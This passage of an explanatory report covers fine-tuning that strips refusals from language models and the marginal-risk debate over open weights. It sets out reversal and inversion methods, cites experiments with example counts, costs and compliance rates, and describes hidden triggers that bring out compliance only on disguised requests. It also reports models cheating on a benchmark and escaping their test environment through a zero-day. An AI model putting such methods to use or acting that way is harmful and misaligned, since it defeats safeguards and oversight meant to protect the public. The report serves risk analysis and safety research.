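# Removing an AI model's refusals by fine-tuning, and whether it matters that the knowledge was already available

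## How refusals are trained and what fine-tuning can change

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and the companies that build these models usually train them to refuse some requests. A *refusal* is when a model declines to answer a request that its developer's policy classes as harmful, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. Further training can undo this. *Refusal removal* means changing the model itself so that it stops refusing, whereas a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and uses a cleverly worded prompt to get a harmful answer.

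### Where the knowledge and the refusals come from

Fine-tuning removes refusals by changing a model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes, the simple processing units that make up a neural network. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with what it should have produced and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The same set of weights stores grammar, chemistry and manners, with no separate part for facts. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the larger of these two models, which anyone can download, has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 60 gigabytes.

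Most of a model's knowledge gets into those numbers during pretraining, the first and most expensive stage. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, largely text from the internet, using tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of chip time. Pretraining produces what developers call a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge about the world but hasn't been specifically trained to respond when a person asks it something.

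That instruction comes in post-training. Developers adjust the model's weights towards examples of good answers, or they let the model produce its own answers and reward the ones they prefer. *Safety fine-tuning* is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI used it to train the gpt-oss models to refuse across a wide range of content, including illicit advice. Developers no longer teach only flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's training, describes models that respond to a risky question with whatever part of the answer is safe, along with cautions and alternatives. On questions with both harmless and harmful uses, this training gave safer results than training on refusals alone. It also makes refusals harder to count, because a response can partly refuse and partly comply.

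Safety fine-tuning changes how a model responds to a request far more than it changes what the model knows. *LIMA* (2023), a paper about turning a pretrained model into an assistant with very little data, proposed a strong version of this claim, the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (training a model to behave as its developer wants) teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and *LIMA* used only 1,000.

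The superficial alignment hypothesis goes too far as a general claim. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) gave models increasing numbers of post-training examples and scored them on standard tests. Reasoning kept improving with more examples, and suitable post-training made the models much better at taking in new knowledge. The hypothesis holds up rather well for refusals, though. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compared aligned models with base models that had received only the superficial part of the change, using tests of mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial part accounted for a significant portion of alignment, most clearly in safety and toxicity. But if post-training can add knowledge, as the results from Raghavendra and colleagues suggest, someone who fine-tunes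 a model for a harmful purpose may give it new knowledge as well as uncover what was already there.

Deleting knowledge from a model is much harder than teaching the model to withhold it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that researchers find it difficult to remove, or even substantially modify, what a model has internalised. Developers can try to keep dangerous text out of pretraining, as OpenAI did with hazardous biological material for gpt-oss. If they don't, or if the filter misses some of it, a model that refuses a question usually still retains whatever it learned about the answer.

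Developers use this gap themselves. Many keep a *helpful-only model*, which answers every request, including harmful ones, so that they can test what the model can do without refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards. Some safeguards are also separate from the model's weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, which anyone can use, runs with additional safeguards, including automatic classifiers that block risky exchanges about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards on Mythos for customers it has vetted. Such classifiers run alongside the model on machines the company controls, so they give no protection once the model runs elsewhere.

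### Who can fine-tune what

Safety fine-tuning is one application of a general technique. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new examples, adjusting either all of its weights or a small set added for the purpose. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so an organisation that wants a specialised model has good reason to start from an existing one. Bengio and colleagues mention models adapted to radiological images, legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages that the big developers serve badly.

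None of these uses has anything to do with harm, but fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by the same procedure whether the examples teach it contract law or teach it to answer what it used to refuse. Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can degrade a model's safeguards.

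Whoever holds a model's weights controls who can fine-tune it. Someone who uses a chatbot through an app, or sends requests to it from their own software, can change only the prompt. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the examples, the company does the training on its own computers, and the customer then uses the altered model without possessing its weights. The company can therefore inspect the data, test the result and cut the customer off. OpenAI appears to run a check for refusals on such jobs. In a thread active in March 2026 on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a job kept failing at a moderation step labelled "refusals".

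Access to this supervised route is shrinking, at least at OpenAI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still cited GPT-5 as a model that customers can fine-tune. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May, and existing customers can start no new jobs after 6 January 2027. Other companies still offer fine-tuning. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's company blog, davevoutila (2026) told current customers that they could keep training these two older OpenAI models with Microsoft. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl reported that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models and that Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude.

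With an *open-weight model* there is no company in the loop. The developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download them, run them and train them further on whatever they like. (Many people call such models "open source", which is usually inaccurate, since most developers keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

Papers disagree about how much it matters whether safeguards are removed through open weights or through a company's fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restricting open models, points out that researchers have broken the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, and argues that restricting open weights would therefore not fix the underlying weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts this but argues that removal is far cheaper when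 the weights are public, and that nobody can reverse it. The second argument seems stronger, because a company that discovers a flaw in its fine-tuning service can fix the service or, like OpenAI, wind it down, while the publisher of open weights has no such option.

### Why nobody can take open weights back

Casper and colleagues illustrate the point with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month from one hosting site when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.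 OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that, after release, attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals and it would have no means of adding protections or revoking access.

Hosting sites can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

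Developers also can't monitor a model that users download and run on their own machines. When a closed model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and suspend accounts. Developers can ship filters with downloadable weights, but users can switch them off. Of a closed model's protections, only those trained into the weights are part of the downloaded model itself, and fine-tuning can change them.

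The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one needs a single high-end graphics processor, but the largest open models need far more. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. However, WYSU's public-radio story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but had become dramatically more accessible within a few months. The difficulty of fine-tuning also provides less protection than it might seem to because, as Tse and colleagues observe, someone who has modified a model can share the modified copy, and everyone after that needs only the means to run it.

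*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, which is a large part of their appeal. A clinic can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can examine its internals in ways that a closed model does not permit. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research that became possible when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Even critics of open release often do not call for a ban. The chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, said in August 2026 that he did not favour banning open weights outright and wanted mandatory safety testing for all models, as Defense One (2026) reported.

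### Three separate questions

People arguing about refusal removal often conflate three questions: whether the model will answer, whether the answer is correct and useful, and whether the person could have managed without it. For example, fine-tuning may get a model to explain how to open a particular make of lock when it previously refused. The explanation may still be wrong, or correct in outline but too general to help someone open the lock. Even if it is correct and useful, a locksmith's manual may explain the same method more clearly.

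Whether a model will answer is a question about its behaviour, and is the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers send the model a set of harmful requests and record the *compliance rate*, the share it answers instead of refusing. A high rate shows only that the refusals are gone, since a model that answered every request with confident nonsense would score 100%.

Correctness and usefulness depend on ability, which refusals can hide. Anthropic tested whether an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, could run an online influence campaign on its own. The fully trained version refused, which left unclear whether the model was incapable or unwilling. The helpful-only version attempted the task but remained well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. The result for Mythos 5.1 was less clear. Its helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its warning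 thresholds for manipulation, but Anthropic called the finding inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and measured success against simulated people. So even without refusals, a good score may not translate into real harm.

Whether the person could have managed without the model depends on the person and on what other resources are available. Answering this requires a comparison, or *baseline*, such as internet search or the models already in circulation. The risk a model adds beyond the baseline is its *marginal risk*. The most direct test is an uplift study, in which researchers give some people the model and others only the baseline resources, then compare how well they do at the same task. The results depend on who takes part, because an expert may gain little from a model that would help a beginner a lot. For this reason, the NTIA, a US government agency,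 focused its concern about chemical and biological risks on non-experts in the *public safety* chapter of its 2024 report on open models.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harmful performance in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. It concluded that even this version stayed below its own threshold for "High" capability, which is based on what the model can do. It also found that on most of the biological tests, one or more open models from other developers already came close to the altered gpt-oss. This provides a baseline for comparing models, but doesn't measure what a person could achieve with no model at all.

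People disagree about how much danger it adds to remove a capable model's refusals. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) argues that doing so exposes people to serious new danger. Others argue that such a model mostly repeats what a patient person could already find with a search engine.

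## The argument that the information was available anyway

People who see little danger in refusal removal usually start by pointing out that language models learn mostly from public text, so somebody has probably already published whatever a model can recite about a weapon or a fraud. A person set on serious harm will put up with a few days of searching, and a refusal delays them no longer than that. The same refusal also turns away a toxicology student or a security engineer with a legitimate question.

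The argument is stronger when it includes the steps that come after reading the information. Someone with the right document still needs materials, equipment, skill and some luck, and suppliers, spam filters and the police can get in the way at each step. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggested that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks, and that stronger interventions might be possible at later stages.

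Defenders of open release add that closed models aren't safe either. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, warns that people can breach or misuse closed models too. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories and reads it as an attempt to head off US restrictions on open-weight models. Nvidia, which signed it, accepts that people can misuse open models but holds that such risks "are not unique to open systems", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute, since Nvidia sells the chips that people run open models on and Anthropic, the most prominent sceptic, sells access to closed models.

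These points are all about marginal risk, and few people now object in principle to judging models by it. The earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for open release. It's also more practical than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability with much confidence, but a comparison can still be meaningful.

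People who agree on marginal risk as the measure still have to find out how large it is. "It was available anyway" is a claim that the marginal risk is close to zero, and somebody has to check that claim.

### Six steps, and seven studies that mostly skipped some

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a framework from computer security to do the checking in six steps. The steps are easiest to follow with an example such as spear phishing (scam emails written for one particular victim).

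1. Name the threat: who would do what, and with what resources. A lone scammer works differently from a state agency.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish what already protects people, such as spam filters, warnings built into operating systems, and fraud law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
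5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty, for example about how fast models will improve or get cheaper.

They then picked seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that people commonly attribute to open-weight models, and scored them against these steps. Six of the seven were incomplete. On step 4, evidence of marginal risk, four studies had none, two had partial evidence, and only Thiel and colleagues' study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material fully met the requirement.

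The gaps were often basic. Hazell's study of spear phishing described how a model could write the emails, but did not examine whether they would get past email providers' defences. Musser worked out how much a propagandist would save on writing. He left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to be much larger. Gopal and colleagues' 2023 study of pandemic agents did not compare its results with what was already on the internet.

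This isn't evidence that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. A study with no baseline doesn't show whether a model adds risk. Anyone who claims that the information was available anyway also has to complete the same six steps.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to two cases and got opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had both automated such searches for years and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. This second judgment is a problem for the availability argument, because Photoshop had made such images possible for decades. With open-weight models, people with no particular skill could now produce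 them, of specific individuals and in vast numbers.

The verdict on software flaws has held up poorly. It rested on the explicit assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't shift dramatically. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Anthropic argued in a September 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, poses a major risk of cyberattacks. The complaint about method has held up better. Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, but they found in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models against that baseline.

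As its inventors acknowledge, the framework has no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of.

### Who the added harm comes from

Step 1 matters more than it may seem to, because different people gain different amounts from the same model. A simple formula keeps track of this. Divide the people who might attempt some harm into groups, and call each group g. For each group, let n be the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that one success does. A 1 marks the world with the model and a 0 the world without it. Then:

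added harm = Σ_g h_g (n_g1 p_g1 − n_g0 p_g0)

The expected harm the model adds in each group is the harm of a success multiplied by the difference between the expected number of successes with the model and without it. The total is the sum over all groups.

In an example with invented numbers, ten expert teams and 10,000 beginners attempt the same task, and the model makes both groups somewhat better at it.

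| Group | Attempts | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Expected successes without | Expected successes with | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert teams | 10 | 20% | 21% | 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Beginners | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The experts would have succeeded at nearly the same rate without the model. The beginners still almost always fail, with 9,995 failures expected in 10,000 attempts, but they account for 4 of the 4.1 added successes. So the claim that determined people would have found the information anyway can be true even when nearly all of the added risk comes from other people.

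The claim that it makes little difference to a determined person whether a model supplies the information is close to true by definition, if "determined" describes someone who will keep looking until they have it. How many less determined people there are, and how much the model helps them, are separate questions.

The result is sensitive to the inputs, including the number of beginners and the harm per success. With 200 beginners instead of 10,000, the same improvement adds only 0.08 successes, slightly less than the experts add. Online fraud attracts huge numbers of people and biological attacks very few, so an answer for one is weak evidence about the other. If a successful expert team does 40 times as much damage as a successful beginner, the two groups in the table add equal harm.

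The third is the number of attempts, which people tend to forget because they think of a model as improving the odds of someone who is already trying. A model that answers readily may also lead people to try who otherwise never would have. If 2,000 more beginners try and succeed at the improved rate, the expected successes rise to 6, and the group adds 5 successes instead of 4.

The sum can also be negative. A beginner who trusts a confident wrong answer may do worse than one who had to read a textbook, and defenders who use the same model may lower every attacker's chance of success. The formula favours the availability argument in one respect, because it assumes that a success does the same harm, h, with or without the model. If a model makes each success more damaging, the formula needs separate values, h₁ with the model and h₀ without it.

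### What "accessible" can mean

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "available" or "accessible" to describe at least five different conditions. The earlier example of opening a particular make of lock can illustrate them.

The method for opening a lock may be *published* in a trade manual in some library. It may be *findable* by someone who doesn't know the name of the mechanism or that the manual exists. It may be *understandable* to a reader without a locksmith's training. Someone may have *assembled* it into a plan that lists the tools, puts the steps in order and resolves the contradictions between sources. And it may be *usable in practice*, so that a person with the instructions can get the lock open.

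People who say "it's all on the internet" have usually shown only that the information is published. A refusal matters only if one of the later conditions isn't met for a particular person and the model would have supplied what was missing.

A model that repeats its training data doesn't add to the information already available, but it can make that information much easier to find and understand. A person can describe what they want in everyday words, get an answer suited to their level, and ask about anything they didn't follow. Whether the model can also assemble the information into a sound plan depends on how capable it is, and a weak model may produce a bad plan that looks good. For physical tasks, a model probably helps least with carrying out the plan, because much of the skill is *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing.

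Digital tasks are different because the model can often do the work itself. Someone who has a model write a persuasive email doesn't need to learn how to write one, and the people who made fake sexual images didn't need to learn Photoshop. The availability argument is therefore strongest for physical harms that require hands-on skill and weakest for harms that consist entirely of text, code or images.

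The argument fails completely when a model works out something that nobody has published. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, broke out of their closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. They got in partly by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw for which no fix yet exists. Searching published sources would not have revealed the flaw, because nobody had written about it. Kapoor and colleagues had already raised this possibility in biology when they criticised Gopal and colleagues for not examining whether models could contribute anything novel, which would raise the marginal risk.

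Claims about access to models need the same care as claims about access to information. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on how developers give access to AI systems, separates three things that the word "open" can conflate: resourcing (such as the computing infrastructure to run a model), technical usability, and utility. An open-weight model that needs a rack of expensive processors is public, but few people can use it, much like an untranslated monograph. It would be inconsistent to count every obscure manual as available to everybody and then dismiss the danger of a model with its refusals removed because few people could run it.

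### What refusals are worth, and what release costs

"With the model" and "without the model" can describe two different comparisons. The first is between the model with its refusals removed and the same model with them intact, which shows how much harm the refusals prevent. The second compares the model with its refusals removed to a world in which its developer never released it. This shows how much harm the release adds, assuming somebody removes the refusals.

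Extending the invented example shows both. The expected number of successes was 3 without any model and 7.1 with a model that answers everything. Suppose the same model with its refusals intact would bring the number to 3.5, since it still helps a little with innocent-looking questions. While they stay in place, the refusals prevent 3.6 expected successes. Releasing the model therefore adds 0.5 expected successes if the refusals stay in place, and 4.1 if someone removes them and shares the result.

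The developer of a closed model can reasonably hope to stay near 3.5, but the developer of an open-weight model can't count on that. A test showing that the model refuses nearly every harmful request is evidence about the 3.5 figure, but not about the 7.1. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore urges companies to test every model both with and without its safeguards and to publish both results. Without the test that leaves the safeguards off, nobody can tell how much risk would follow if they failed.

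Now suppose that an equally able model with no refusals is already in circulation. The world is at 7.1 before the new model arrives, and anyone who wants unrestricted answers can get them. Compared with the world as it now stands, both the value of the new model's refusals and the harm added by its release shrink towards zero. This is the most persuasive version of the availability argument because the existing model, unlike a library, can find, explain and assemble the information as well as the new one can.

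The argument that the information was available anyway depends on conditions that may not hold. Williams and colleagues examined a closely related case, in which an AI company considers weakening its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. They list three conditions that must all hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same.

For the argument to hold, bad actors have to know about the other model. Williams and colleagues question this, since information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and people may stick with a famous model rather than use a riskier one they haven't heard of. Bad actors also have to be able to switch easily, which is questionable too, particularly when it means moving from a hosted chatbot to an open model that they must run themselves. Finally, having both models must give them no more than having one. Williams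 and colleagues think this unlikely, because two models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone.

Their reasoning applies to open-weight models with some adjustment. It is easier to establish that two models are equally capable when both can be downloaded, since anyone can run the same tests on each. A company comparing its model with a closed competitor's may have to rely on press releases. The problem of awareness is, if anything, worse for open-weight models. With their refusals removed, a little-known model and the most popular open model may score the same on every test, but many more people will come across the popular one.

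This argument doesn't apply to accidental harm, such as when someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot. The number of people harmed this way grows with the number who use models that give such advice, so a second unsafe model adds victims even if an equally unsafe one is already available.

### How small increases add up

Another problem with comparing each new model with those already released is that every release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose each release raises the risk by 5% over the level just before it. An increase that small is unlikely to cause alarm, and a trial with a few dozen volunteers could easily miss it. But after ten such releases the risk would be 1.63 times its original level, and after fifty it would be more than 11 times that level, even though no single release added more than 5%.

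*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two ways of comparing. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already released. In the example, the tenth release looks 5% worse against the post-AI baseline, but measured against the pre-AI baseline, the world has become 63% more dangerous since the first release. Developers don't consistently state which baseline they are using, and the paper recommends that they do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most mature safety-critical industries judge acceptability against a stable baseline.

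Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can withdraw them, so whatever they add to the baseline is permanent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that developers shouldn't justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger goes further in a blog post called *marginal risk is bs*. He points out that a developer who wants to make a large advance can split it into small ones and pass a marginal-risk test every time while moving just as fast. Small advances by different developers also add up. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. He also objects on moral grounds that a laboratory that might leak a dangerous virus does not become acceptable because a second laboratory is equally careless.

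A commenter on Krueger's post used an invented case to show that the first reckless developer may account for most of the danger. Suppose that each of several developers has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and that the first such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe. With two developers the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, and Krueger accepted that it corrected his rougher estimate. But the case also illustrates his complaint, since the third developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk even though catastrophe is very likely.

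The accumulation objection depends on each release adding something. Ten equally capable models, all stripped of refusals, would mostly duplicate one another, so the later ones would add little to the first. The objection applies when each model is a little more capable than the last, which is roughly the present situation, since open models follow closely behind closed frontier models that keep improving.

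Developers can reasonably reply that holding back one release changes little if others go ahead. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised OpenAI for judging its gpt-oss release against existing models, which it called "a moving target". But it reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, similar models would still have been available a month or two later. In the example, if one of the ten developers drops out and isn't replaced, the risk multiplies by 1.55 instead of 1.63. If another developer takes its place, the increase in risk is only delayed.

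That reply works for a single developer deciding about a single model, but not for a government or a group of companies negotiating a common rule, because they are deciding about all ten releases. Each developer who relies on it also helps make it true for the others. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a person who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, but some courts hold all of the owners liable.

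### Whether smaller attacks would come first

Slow accumulation would be less worrying if people noticed it in time. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people probably would notice in time if the danger were human misuse. His premise is that the public resents paying to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, then reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one does. He concludes that prevention is worth political effort only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

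He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Hacking with open-weight models doesn't meet it, because although the hacking would cause billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks are the harder case. Alexander takes some comfort from the record of such attacks by non-state groups, since the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list is zero. He also reasons that AI will make an attacker twice as effective before it makes one 1,000 times more effective. In his scenario, an attack that would have killed one person kills two, and the government panics and bans everything.

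Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the short time between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If, for illustration, attempts came at random, on average once every two years, and the dangerous interval lasted six months, the chance of at least one attempt in that time would be about 22%. Alexander answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. This does help his case, since at two attempts a year the chance would rise to about 63%. He also answers that hacking alone will be enough to get people's attention.

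Neither answer is complete. An early attack serves as a warning only if investigators discover that the attacker used AI, which is harder when the model ran on the attacker's own computer and no company has a record of the conversation. And a wave of hacking might lead governments to restrict models that are good at hacking but not those that are good at biology.

The ban he expects would also come too late for any open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The warning is useful only if it comes before the really dangerous model is published.

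## Experiments that remove refusals by further training

In October 2023, three research groups published similar experiments. Each took chat models that usually refused harmful requests, trained them a little further, and counted how many such requests they then answered. Some models went from answering almost none to answering almost all. Those models are now outdated, but researchers who ran similar tests on newer models in 2026 saw much the same drop in refusals, and work done in between explains much of why it happens.

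### Erosion, reversal and inversion

Further training can weaken refusals in three ways. The first, erosion, happens by accident. Someone fine-tunes a model on harmless material, such as medical questions, and the model then refuses less often, even though none of the new examples concerned refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its earlier training, as neural networks tend to do when they learn something new. Or helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, since the new examples all teach the model to do what the user asks.

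Reversal means deliberately training a model on examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Developers teach refusals by the same procedure, using examples in which the assistant refuses. The retrained model generalises, becoming willing to answer harmful requests on subjects the examples didn't cover.

Inversion changes the reward used in reinforcement learning, a method developers often use for safety fine-tuning. A grader scores the model's own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This teaches the model to refuse harmful requests if refusals score high, but the same process teaches it to comply if the grader rewards compliance instead. Nobody has to write example answers. OpenAI used a reward of this kind when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might. The model must already comply occasionally, because a reward can only strengthen behaviour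 that the model already shows.

### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues tried to remove refusals from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta with about seven billion weights. They tested it on 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 rated every response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as compliance. The original model complied with 0.3% of the instructions. After training on ten harmful examples it complied with 50%, and after 50 examples with 80.3%. Using 100 examples made no further difference. The researchers had checked that none of the test instructions appeared in the training examples, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

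Supervised fine-tuning services have also yielded compliant models, both in this study and in later ones that Casper and colleagues cite.

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether further training could remove refusals from eight open-weight models from five organisations. Before this training, the models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful questions. After training on 100 examples, which took about an hour on one graphics processor, every model answered at least 98%. The test questions came from three categories of harm that were excluded from the training examples.

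The examples were all in English, but a Llama 2 model trained on them also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The original model already answered about 19% of the questions in each of those languages, compared with none in English. Each example consisted of one question and one answer, but the compliance carried over into longer conversations. In 28 of 30 conversations that opened with a harmful answer, the next answer was also harmful.

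The fine-tuning barely changed the models' general abilities. On six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and comprehension, the average score of the larger Llama 2 model in the study fell from 55.8 to 55.1, and that of the smaller one rose from 47.2 to 47.3.

Both studies used fairly small models, so they didn't show whether a larger model's refusals would be harder to remove. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested the largest Llama 2 model, which was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned one refused five, or 0.6%. The project cost less than $200, and the model's scores on two general tests went up by a hundredth each.

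Lermen and colleagues also tested the altered model on 103 prompts about copyright, a subject their training examples did not cover. The model refused only about a dozen. They did not release the model or the training examples, to avoid giving them to someone who would misuse them.

### What happens to newer models

The clearest recent figures come from *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), which proposes a way of fine-tuning that keeps refusals intact. For comparison, Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned five newer open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba in the ordinary way. After training on ten harmful examples, these models complied with between 67.5% and 79% of harmful prompts across three test sets. Size made no visible difference, though the models ranged from two billion to 14 billion weights.

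Researchers presenting a defence have some reason to want a weak comparison, but these numbers are in line with the earlier ones. All five models came out in 2024, about a year after Llama 2, so the results can't show whether more recent safety fine-tuning is harder to reverse.

The evidence on erosion is much less consistent. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned two models on the same harmless material and got quite different results. The table compares some of their compliance rates with those from the other two studies.

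| Model | Harmless training material | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | General instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Llama 2 7B | Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Summaries of conversations | 1.8% | 2.0% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama 2 7B | School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
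| Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | about 7% | 34–39% | Asif and Amiri |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | about 7% | 33–38% | Asif and Amiri |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics barely reduced Llama 2's refusals, but after fine-tuning on it, Llama 3.1 complied with over a third of test prompts, and a small Gemma 2 model complied with between 39% and 46%. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, since the 2023 study found that more aggressive training weakened refusals more. The papers also used different test prompts and judges.

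Some models keep their refusals after fine-tuning, at least on simple tests. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* that a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for medicine by another group answered none of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a clinic therefore can't know without testing whether its refusals survived. The test also needs to cover many kinds of harm, because in the 2023 study refusals eroded consistently more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

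Inversion is the least documented of the three. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded the smaller gpt-oss model for complying when harmful requests came in a particular disguise. Before training, the model answered none of the plain requests in a standard test and 8.1% of the disguised ones, so there were already some compliant answers to reinforce. After training, it answered harmful requests mainly when they were disguised.

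A tester who tried only plain requests on such a model could easily conclude that its refusals were intact. Reversal can produce the same difference in behavior. In the 2024 study, one altered version of Llama 2 complied with 7.6% of plain harmful requests and with 90.9% when a secret trigger was added.

### Why so little training is enough

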